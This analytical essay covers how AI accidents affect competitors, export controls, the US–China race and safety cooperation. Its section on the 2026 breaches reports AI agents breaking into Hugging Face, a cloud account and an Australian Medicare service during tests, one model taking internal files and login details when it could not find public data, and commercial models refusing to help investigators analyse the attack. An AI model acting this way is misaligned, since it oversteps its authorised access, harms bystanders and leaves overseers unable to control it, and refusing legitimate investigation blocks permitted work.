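Share prices roughly show whether investors expect an accident to hurt or help competitors. In an event study, researchers use the rest of the market to estimate how a company's shares would have moved without the accident, then compare that with how they actually moved. The table shows results for the Three Mile Island accident and for eight nonfatal Boeing incidents in the first half of 2024.

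| Accident and period | Companies | Average change relative to the market |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, five weeks | 83 American electric utilities | −4.0% |
| | Utilities with at least 20% nuclear capacity | −6.6% |
| | Utilities with Babcock & Wilcox reactors | −6.9% |
| Boeing incidents, three days each | Boeing | −3.7% |
| | Airbus | +2.1% |
| | Embraer | +2.5% |
| | Airlines with mainly Boeing fleets | −1.5% |
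| | Airlines with few or no Boeing aircraft | +1.2% |

*A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents* (Aktar, 2005) reports the nuclear figures, which come from Bowen and colleagues. Utilities that more closely resembled the owner of Three Mile Island lost more. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* warns that adding up daily share movements in this way can mislead, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

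Chernobyl also lowered the share prices of American utilities, although their reactors had a different design. One earlier team found the largest losses among utilities with only a little nuclear power, which is hard to explain. Aktar studied a larger group of 99 utilities and found that those with more nuclear capacity and existing trouble with the regulator lost more than others, as did those with reactors near big cities. Oil company shares rose because investors expected demand for other fuels to grow.

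The Boeing results come from *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025). Investors treated the incidents as Boeing's problem, so its competitors gained. After the most famous incident, in which a panel tore off an Alaska Airlines plane in mid-air, Boeing's shares fell by 6.0% over three days and Airbus's rose by 4.4%.

The averages look more precise than they are. Three of the eight incidents happened within five days in March, so their three-day periods overlap, although Cró and colleagues use statistical tests meant to allow for this. Embraer's largest gain, 7.4%, came in a period when American Airlines ordered 90 Embraer jets, which probably explains much of it. But Airbus gained in all eight periods, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear.

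An airline crash can hurt or help rival airlines. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rivals' shares rise when few people die and fall after large disasters. When many people die, passengers seem to become afraid of flying in general instead of avoiding one airline. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) found that crashes hurt other airlines in general, but that those competing most directly with the crashed airline gained some of its passengers.

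AI developers are in a similar position to airlines. They use similar technology to one another and depend on public tolerance, as nuclear operators do, but they sell close substitutes, as aircraft makers do. An accident at one company will probably help its rivals if it looks like that company's carelessness, and hurt them if it looks like a flaw in all advanced AI.

How much an accident harms an industry depends less on the number of deaths than on whether people think it could happen again elsewhere. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, but it hurt the whole nuclear industry. Minor AI accidents may not bring developers together, because companies can blame them on a competitor and carry on as before.

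### The breaches of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 caused some shared harm, but much less than Three Mile Island did. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff didn't know about the break-in for several days. The models also got into a customer's account at Modal, a cloud company, according to *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (Claims Journal, 2026).

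An experimental OpenAI model was asked to find out how much public money the Australian state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it couldn't find the figures, it gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics service and downloaded internal files and login details. OpenAI says the model didn't reach patient records. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that the company apologised on 28 September for this and other intrusions during training in June, and admitted that it should have told the authorities sooner. By early October, five Australian institutions were known to be affected.

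OpenAI and Anthropic have both had this problem. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

Bystanders bore most of the immediate burden. Hugging Face had to investigate the attack, although its co-founder Thomas Wolf said the agents had stolen no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. The Australian agencies had to work out what the models had taken. Neither the agencies nor Hugging Face had any say in how OpenAI ran its training and tests.

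OpenAI's accident gave at least one competitor, the Chinese company Z.ai, excellent publicity. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, they refused because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* also reports that the analysts switched to a Chinese model. They used Z.ai's open-weight model GLM 5.2 to examine a record of more than 17,000 events. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later told a conference in Dublin that companies using Chinese models were risking their security.

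Other competitors feared new rules. The models that attacked Hugging Face were closed, but many people expected open-weight models to have the same abilities within months. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter within days urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed later, while Anthropic did not. The letter shows that companies thought OpenAI's accident could limit their own freedom to release models, but it doesn't show that the accident had this effect.

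The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the industry is weaker evidence of shared harm than it looks. Reuters reported in September that it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. But Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so public alarm about OpenAI's role can't have started it.

OpenAI also paused training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, until it had stricter safeguards. Such a pause gives competitors time to catch up or pull ahead. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, according to ABC News. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". The two American rivals seem to have treated the danger as partly shared. But Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull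 ahead.

Share prices can't show who gained overall. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when the breach happened. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible, so it is hard to choose the right days for an event study even of listed competitors such as Google's parent company.

### Why shared harm isn't enough

Developers who would all suffer from an accident may still do too little to prevent it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while working at OpenAI, argues that the usual pressures on companies to make safe products are weaker for AI. Normally, customers avoid dangerous products, victims sue and regulators impose fines. But customers can't easily judge how safe an AI model is, regulators often can't either, and many of the victims never bought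 the product.

If being first is valuable, competition pushes developers to cut precautions, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Drug companies also want to be first, but they don't cut safety to a minimum, probably because regulation and lawsuits make unsafe drugs expensive for them. Askell and colleagues accept competition between AI companies but want them to stop cutting precautions to compete.

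"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that make it easier for developers to cooperate on safety: they trust each other, they gain a lot when everyone is careful, they lose little if a rival cheats, they gain little by cheating themselves, and they all suffer badly when nobody is careful. If unsafe AI systems harm every developer, that establishes only the last condition.

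In this example with invented numbers, an accident would cost each of two developers 100, whoever caused it. Each careless developer adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident, and precautions cost 15. The table shows what one developer can expect to lose.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 15 | 25 |
| Developer is careless | 10 | 20 |

Whatever the rival does, a developer loses 5 less by being careless. So both are careless and each loses 20, even though each would lose only 15 if both were careful. An accident would hurt them equally, but half the benefit of each developer's precautions goes to its rival. This is the free-rider problem, in which each party leaves the precautions to others.

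If an accident would harm each developer badly enough, self-interest can lead them all to take precautions. For example, if an accident would cost each developer 200, and one developer's precautions cost 15 but reduce its own expected loss by 20, each developer gains by taking them. A developer that believed its system might kill everyone, itself included, would have a strong reason to be careful even without an agreement.

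A developer's reason to be careful depends on how much its care reduces its own risk, and a reckless rival can make that reduction very small. Suppose each careless developer independently has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. If two developers are careless, the chance of a catastrophe is 99%. If one becomes careful, it falls only to 90%. If both do, it falls to zero in this simplified example. When the danger is greatest, developers can therefore gain a great deal from an agreement to be careful but have little reason to be careful alone.

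Companies also have reasons to underrate large disasters. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a disaster that costs the world a trillion dollars may hurt its owners no more than one just large enough to bankrupt it. Companies close to bankruptcy have even less to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites research linking low profits to less safe products and more workplace injuries. Safety research has a free-rider problem too, because rivals can use the results without paying for them.

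Within one country, a regulator can punish free riders. Askell and colleagues compare INPO with Responsible Care, a safety programme run by the American chemical industry, which experts generally consider less successful. They suggest that INPO worked better because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish companies that ignored it. Insurers could also help, because they don't care which of their customers wins a race. They can pay for safety research that benefits all of them and refuse to cover reckless companies. But no insurer could pay out after a superintelligence had escaped, and no regulator has power over both American and Chinese developers.

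When developers disagree about the danger, the cautious ones expect the others to take advantage of them, which encourages both free riding and racing. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it. A developer that distrusts its rivals could decide instead that the best protection against their carelessness is to build AGI before they do.

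## The argument for securing a lead first

A developer that builds AGI first because it distrusts its rivals reasons much like a government that wants to get ahead of China before it negotiates. The most careful advocates of securing a lead first worry about losing control of AI as much as their critics do. Their argument has four premises: someone will build superintelligence whether or not the United States does; a Chinese victory would be worse than an American one; a country that is well ahead can slow down to make its systems safe; and China will accept serious limits only when it is behind.

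### Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Bessent

In his 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected an intelligence explosion to compress years of progress into a year or less, so the most dangerous period for alignment would also be the most hurried. With a two-year lead over China, American developers could stop for six months to study their systems and still finish first, but with a two-month lead they would have to rush.

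Aschenbrenner also thought a treaty between equals would not hold. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads gains little by secretly building a few more, but a country that secretly restarted an intelligence explosion might win outright. He therefore wanted the United States to get well ahead and protect its laboratories from spies. It could then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

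Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, combines the argument with a call to slow down. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had made progress drastically faster since the summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He thinks they can learn more from today's models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

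Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with an employee's access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of the last step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to stop model theft and unauthorised distillation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) again proposes coordinating with China while "holding the line on export controls".

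Aschenbrenner and Amodei would use part of the lead to work on safety, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent treats the lead itself as the protection. Frudd reports that in his CNBC interview on 20 November, Bessent called the race and the limits on military AI "two very different" matters. He blamed Chinese models for AI-based cyberattacks and said that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

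### How chip controls preserve a lead

Developers need chips to train models and to run them for customers. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the most advanced machines for making these chips, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Since December 2024, the United States has also banned sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of this year's AI chips. These figures come from 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

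Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before. A country's lead in months therefore depends on the ratio between its computing power and its rival's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, which should produce a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

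If the same relationship holds at other ratios, each halving of the American advantage costs a little over three months.

| American advantage in computing power | Lead from computing power alone | Lead after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 16 months | 10 months |
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 10 months | 3 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | none |

The last column assumes that distillation is always worth 6.5 months. It is probably worth less when the gap is small, because a follower that has nearly caught up has less to copy. But the table shows why people who want a lead care so much about chip sales. Sales that doubled China's computing power would cut the current lead roughly in half.

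Washington has not enforced the controls consistently. Trump let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to China in return for a 25% cut for the US government. Amodei called this a "major mistake" in January, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over 'crazy' decision* (2026). By May, American officials had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). But Beijing discouraged the purchases, and in November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders".

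Chinese developers found other sources of computing power. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just under the legal limits and are normally used for gaming and design. One smuggling network relabelled advanced Nvidia chips as an invented brand. The largest loophole was renting. American rules kept Nvidia's best chips out of China but let Chinese companies use them in data centres abroad. According to 80,000 Hours, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers and take it home.

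On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals with an interim rule. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which also increases scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries. It is too recent for anyone to know how much it will slow Chinese developers.

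Much of the testimony that export controls work comes from Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers. Its co-founder Clark (2025) told Congress that the controls had been "deeply consequential", and its representative Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the controls had failed, but he wanted to sell more chips.

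Supporters and critics of export controls both cited the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. Anthropic (2025) estimated that R1 temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6, which seems to show that a developer can succeed despite the controls. But DeepSeek had probably bought its chips before stricter rules took effect in October 2023, so R1 was a poor test of those rules. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made controls even more important.

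There is better evidence that enforcement changes where chips go. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Chinese developers may have rented the same servers instead, so the drop doesn't prove that their models got worse. Controls also give Beijing a reason to build its own chip industry, so they could slow China for a few years but weaken American influence later.

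### If the United States slowed down

The claim that someone will build superintelligence anyway is plausible in the long run, but it understates how much China depends on American work. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride behind the leader to face less wind. The developers can distill American models, copy methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, and buy training data a few months later at a much lower price. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese developers would lose some of this help.

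If American companies tested each new model for six more months before releasing it, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to distill it, so the gap might hardly change. If American laboratories instead halved the computing power they used, figures from the Institute for Progress suggest that they would lose about three months but stay ahead. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate AI on its own without losing its lead.

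But delaying a release would not slow development inside the companies. Unreleased systems could still help build their successors, which worries Amodei most. Limits on computing power or automated research would address this, but they would shorten the lead further. If American development stopped completely, China would have enough chips and talent to continue alone. The first premise is therefore a good argument against a long American halt, but a much weaker one against a slowdown of a few months.

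Stopping distillation would give the United States more room to slow down. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data Chinese developers can extract by 90–99%. However, developers who use an American model to write code can still see each action it takes, even when the company hides the model's reasoning. Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding, according to ChinaTalk, and coding is the skill an AI system most needs to improve itself.

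### Would a Chinese victory be worse?

Advocates of a lead usually start from China's political system. A government that already censors the press and jails its opponents could use superintelligence to watch every citizen and replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Aschenbrenner feared that such a dictatorship could last forever. Anthropic adds that the leading countries will shape the rules for AI everywhere. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, told a Carnegie Endowment podcast that Chinese dominance would spread models reflecting the Communist Party's values.

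In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

Even someone who would much prefer an American victory has to ask how much extra risk to accept for a better chance of it. Suppose an American victory is worth 100 and loss of control is worth 0. If the United States holds back, it has a 60% chance of finishing first, and the winner has a 10% chance of losing control of its system. Racing raises those chances to 80% and 25%. If a Chinese victory is worth 20, racing is slightly better, with an expected value of 63 compared with 61.2. If a Chinese victory is worth 50, holding back is better, with 72 compared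 with 67.5, so the second premise can be true without justifying a race.

An American monopoly would also be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman's warning about a coup applies to whoever commands the winning system, and many foreigners would have no vote on who that is. Some Chinese engineers already fear an American victory. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who imagines a future in which a few technology companies control most resources and everyone else gets weak AI. Liu doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent this and wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone. An American attempt to secure a permanent lead gives people like him a reason to work harder.

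Defenders of an American lead can reply that American leaders still face courts and elections. Trump's party lost the midterm elections in November 2026 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), whereas Chinese voters cannot remove Xi. This difference matters, but it would protect people less if AI could do the work of officials and soldiers, who can now limit a president by refusing orders. The case for a lead would be stronger if Congress limited who may command such a system before anyone built it.

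### Is the lead long enough?

Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work, but Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by only about seven months on average. The American companies' unreleased models may add two months to the gap. Curtis reports in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* that Bessent put the lead at three to six months in April. If the United States slowed down for safety work, it would therefore lose its lead before Amodei got the time he wants, unless it stopped distillation or China slowed down too.

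A seven-month lead could still be useful at the right moment. If a test showed that a new system was deceiving its operators, its developer could spend three months finding the cause. But nobody knows how long solving alignment will take, and people can't do the research ten times faster just because capabilities are growing ten times faster. A government might also save its lead for an emergency and then discover that the emergency had already passed.

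Several companies share the American lead over China, so if Anthropic alone paused for three months, it would still be ahead of DeepSeek but might fall behind OpenAI. Amodei therefore wants an exemption from competition law so that American companies can agree on limits. Critics such as Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) object that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit designed by the leading company could protect its position. This is a good reason to let a government set the limit, but it doesn't show that a limit is unnecessary.

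### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 were a first test of whether leading companies slow down voluntarily. Axios reported that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI paused most work in which its best models use tools. Reuters reported that it also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

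These decisions are evidence that restraint is possible under competition. No law required them, and OpenAI gave up a product launch while it was trying to raise money. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead, though outsiders can't easily check how much.

But both pauses were short, and two weeks is only about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead. OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked other organisations, whereas Aschenbrenner's plan needs a leader that stops before an accident, based only on worrying test results and while its rivals keep going. Both companies also kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it announced its pause, and OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run.

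Anthropic's safety policy shows the same problem. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This supports Aschenbrenner's idea that a lead makes caution possible, but it also gives a company in a close race an excuse to continue. The pauses of 2026 make it likely that companies will give up weeks of their lead after a public failure, but there is little reason to expect that, without a law or an agreement with its rivals, a company would give up six months.

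### Negotiating from strength

In June 2026, Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". A country that is behind may want limits that slow the leader, though it would have little reason to accept them if it expected to win. The Cold War offers some support for this argument. The Soviet Union walked out of talks in 1983 when the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe, but in 1987 it signed a treaty that eliminated all such missiles on both sides. Advocates of negotiating from strength credit the deployment for the treaty, although Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, also wanted to cut military spending and improve relations.

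Other cases suggest that a lead can make agreement harder. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The plan would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries did not agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. A country that is far behind may refuse to negotiate because an agreement would keep it behind.

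China's reaction to Amodei's September essay suggests that Beijing has the same worry about AI. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry said the essay showed Washington wanted "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits the need for cooperation with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. These comments appeared in the state-run Global Times, so they may be bargaining rather than sincere alarm. But if Chinese leaders think this way, an American warning about superintelligence will sound to them like another attempt to hold China back.

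The New Indian Express makes a related objection based on a game-theory paper from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the paper's scenarios, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, and cutting its chip supply does not change that belief. Amodei could answer that chip controls slow the sprint, which gives the leader time to pause even if the follower's beliefs stay the same, though this holds only while the controls remain effective.

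Export controls have not prevented every agreement. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after Washington announced the November chip rule, and they still agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. A government can also impose controls without using hostile language. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but thinks that Amodei's adversarial description of China makes a good outcome less likely. Washington could restrict the same chips and say publicly what China would have to do for the restrictions to end.

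### When a lead and cooperation fit together

A lead helps cooperation when the leader uses it to take the first step. If the United States limited its own training runs and let outsiders confirm this, Beijing would have better evidence that the warnings about superintelligence were sincere. China would take a greater risk by moving first because it is behind. The United States could also negotiate over things that don't change who is ahead, such as a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons. Bessent is right that the two countries can keep agreements on such issues separate from their competition.

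They are much harder to separate when the agreement concerns the speed of AI development. Suppose both countries stopped training more capable models while China was seven months behind. China would stay behind throughout the pause, so it would probably ask for more chips in return. If Washington refused to discuss chips, Beijing would have to accept second place and trust the United States not to restart first. If Washington agreed, China could use the chips to catch up quickly if the pause broke down.

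The United States could compromise by giving China some of the benefits of advanced AI without the means to train a rival system. For example, American companies could run models for Chinese hospitals and laboratories on chips kept outside China. Aschenbrenner's offer to share benefits is similar, and it would make coming second less frightening for China. But the new American limits on remote access and Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers restrict this kind of access.

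A lead is most useful for cooperation when it is moderate, so that the leader can make concessions and still stay ahead, while the follower has enough power to hold it to its promises. When the lead is only a few weeks, neither country can slow down alone without risking first place. When it is so large that the leader seems about to gain a decisive advantage, the follower may prefer sabotage to a treaty that it expects the winner to ignore.

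## Safety work that rivals can share

A country can stay ahead of its rival and still help it avoid accidents, as long as the help makes the rival's AI safer without making it much more capable. Safety collaboration means joint or coordinated work to reduce AI risks, from agreeing on definitions to running a shared laboratory. What a rival could gain from this work depends mostly on what the two countries share with each other.

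*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. In Seoul in 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union coordinated by signing a statement of shared aims for AI. Later that year, the American and British AI safety institutes collaborated by testing OpenAI's o1 model together. Coordination is easier for rivals because neither has to give the other access to anything.

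### From shared words to shared laboratories

Vocabulary is the safest thing for rivals to share. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a promise to cooperate on it could refer to runaway AI, hackers or both. English terms can be just as ambiguous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) uses "verification" for showing that a system meets its specification. Bucknall and colleagues also use it for checking whether a country is keeping an agreement. Two governments could both promise to fund "verification research" and pay for different work.

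In September 2026 the Chinese analyst Liu Chong proposed that the United States and China agree on terminology for AI risks without sharing model parameters. Anyone who has a model's parameters can run it, copy it or remove its safeguards, but sharing a definition doesn't make any of these possible.

Differences in how governments define loss of control can have practical consequences. OpenAI could still stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face once it knew about them. The incident counts as loss of control if the term means AI acting without permission, but not if it means that people can no longer stop the system. If two governments had promised to warn each other about every loss of control, one might leave such an incident unreported in good faith, and the other might think it had broken its promise. Agreeing on terms gives a rival almost no technical help, but each country will probably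 push for definitions that cover the other's accidents and leave out its own.

Incident reports let developers learn from each other's accidents, as nuclear operators do. If an agent escapes from its test environment through a flaw in widely used software, a report would let every other developer check for the same flaw. Bucknall and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss accidents that companies keep quiet. A rival could use a report to attack systems that still have the flaw, which software companies often deal with by fixing a flaw before they publish it. A rival could also work out from the agent's actions how capable an unreleased model is. This is harder to prevent, because a report that leaves out what the model did may be useless.

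Shared test methods help each country understand the other's results. If an American laboratory announces that its model passed a test for deception, Chinese scientists can't judge the claim without knowing how the test worked. But a developer that wants its model to get better at hacking can also use a shared hacking test to measure its progress.

A laboratory can share safety research without negotiation by publishing it. A rival can then move some of its own safety researchers to capability work, but it may also use a safety method that it would never have funded itself. Researchers in the two countries already write papers together. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

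Joint projects, such as a proposed international computing cluster for safety research, could pay for experiments that are too expensive for universities. But members of the cluster could learn a lot about each other's methods and equipment, and one might secretly use the computers to train other models or hide a flaw in the shared software. Large joint projects are also slow. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that several rival powers are building together in France, was nine years behind schedule in 2025. An AI safety project with that kind of delay would be studying systems that were no longer in use.

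### Four risks of helping a rival

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether any proposed cooperation could make the most advanced AI more capable, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness.

Bucknall and colleagues apply these criteria to four areas and conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or evaluations. Verification usually confirms a claim the developer has already made, so it rarely reveals a new way to improve a model. Protocols, such as common rules for reporting incidents, mostly write down what both sides already know. Infrastructure has many uses, some harmful, and evaluations may require knowledge that governments keep secret. Bucknall and colleagues don't think rivals should avoid these two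 harder areas altogether.

Even protocols can favour one side. Bucknall and colleagues describe how China can require foreign companies to follow international telecommunications standards that Chinese companies promoted and benefit from, though they consider such abuse an exception.

Casper and Mindermann are more optimistic about evaluations and include some of them among the "areas of mutual interest" in which developers risk little by working together. They compare this cooperation to that of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. Mindermann co-wrote both this publication and the one by Bucknall and colleagues, and the later one cites the earlier, so this is not independent support for Bucknall and colleagues' approach.

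The table applies the four criteria to three examples.

| Risk | Method for verifying computing use | Test for dangerous biological knowledge | Alignment technique that makes a model more useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the most advanced AI more capable | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Helps the rival catch up | Unlikely | Possible | Likely if the technique is secret |
| Exposes other secrets | Possible | Likely | Unlikely |
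| Gives the rival a chance to do harm | Possible | Low for a written test, higher with access to models | Low |

A method for verifying computing use could show that a training run stayed under an agreed limit. Knowing how to measure this doesn't help anyone train a better model. The main danger is that an inspector might learn about a data centre's chips or security while measuring. A country that helped design the method might also build in a backdoor that let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide.

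A test for dangerous biological knowledge is harder to share because a good set of questions and answers could help someone make a weapon. Testers also use techniques that draw out a model's best performance, and these can improve its results on ordinary tasks. For instance, researchers found that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers now build this instruction into their products.

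The two countries could share the design of the test instead. In an uplift study, one group of people attempts a task with an AI model and another attempts it without one, so that researchers can measure how much the model helps. American and Chinese scientists could agree on how to choose the groups and what result should stop a release, while each country wrote its own tasks and kept them secret. The United States has a strong interest in Chinese developers running such tests, because terrorists could download an open-weight Chinese model as easily as anyone else. Casper and Mindermann report that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse and that others are close to releasing similarly capable open-weight models.

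The alignment technique is the hardest of the three to share safely. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This makes models less likely to give harmful answers, but also makes them much better assistants. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger without this training. A rival that got such a technique while it was still secret would gain a much more useful model as well as a safer one. Developers everywhere now use reinforcement learning from human feedback, so sharing further work on its weaknesses gives away much less.

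The four criteria leave out whether both countries see the danger the same way. Qi (2025), in *超越二元论*, a Chinese study of AI relations between countries, argues that countries that disagree about how serious a risk is will differ in their safety measures and willingness to cooperate. A government may therefore not use a harmless method if it sees no need for it. Qi also classifies risks by how easy they are to identify, and technical faults are usually easier to identify than slow, indirect effects. This is a reason to start with concrete failures, such as an agent that evades its monitors, and leave for later general questions about AI's effects on society.

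### What Washington told Moscow about nuclear locks

During the Cold War, the United States decided it would be safer if the Soviet Union had better control over its nuclear weapons. A permissive action link keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code, so a soldier who steals a warhead or disobeys orders can't set it off. In 1960 members of Congress visited American bases in Europe and were alarmed to find nuclear bombs on allied planes with little to stop an unauthorised take-off. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

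American officials also wanted the Soviet Union to know about the locks. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed them at a public arms control meeting in Michigan. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared "basic designs", while Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, says that it shared only the concept. The concept may have been enough, because the first locks were simple combination locks that Soviet nuclear weapons engineers had the skill to build themselves.

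The United States was less willing to share later locks, which were more complicated and closely connected to the warhead's inner workings. It withheld them from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan after its 1998 nuclear tests. Explaining how the locks worked could have revealed secrets about American warheads or shown how to get around the locks. Pakistani officials also feared that American devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. Yet from 1994 the United States shared complex safety technology with Russia.

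Ding concludes that political drawbacks and the fear of spreading weapons technology don't fully explain this pattern. A country can pass on a simple safety idea even to a bitter enemy, but more complex technology depends on tacit knowledge, which engineers pick up through practice and find hard to write down. To share that knowledge without giving away secrets, scientists on both sides need to have worked together long enough to trust each other. American and Russian weapons scientists had such a relationship in the 1990s, while American scientists had much weaker ties with Chinese and Pakistani scientists.

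Four cases are too few to separate the effect of trust between scientists from everything else that was different about Russia. Washington and Moscow were on unusually good terms in the 1990s, and Russia already had an advanced arsenal, so it had less to learn from American secrets. But if Ding is right that sharing complex safety methods requires trust between researchers, the US and China need to start building that trust before an AI emergency.

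### Why alignment is not a lock

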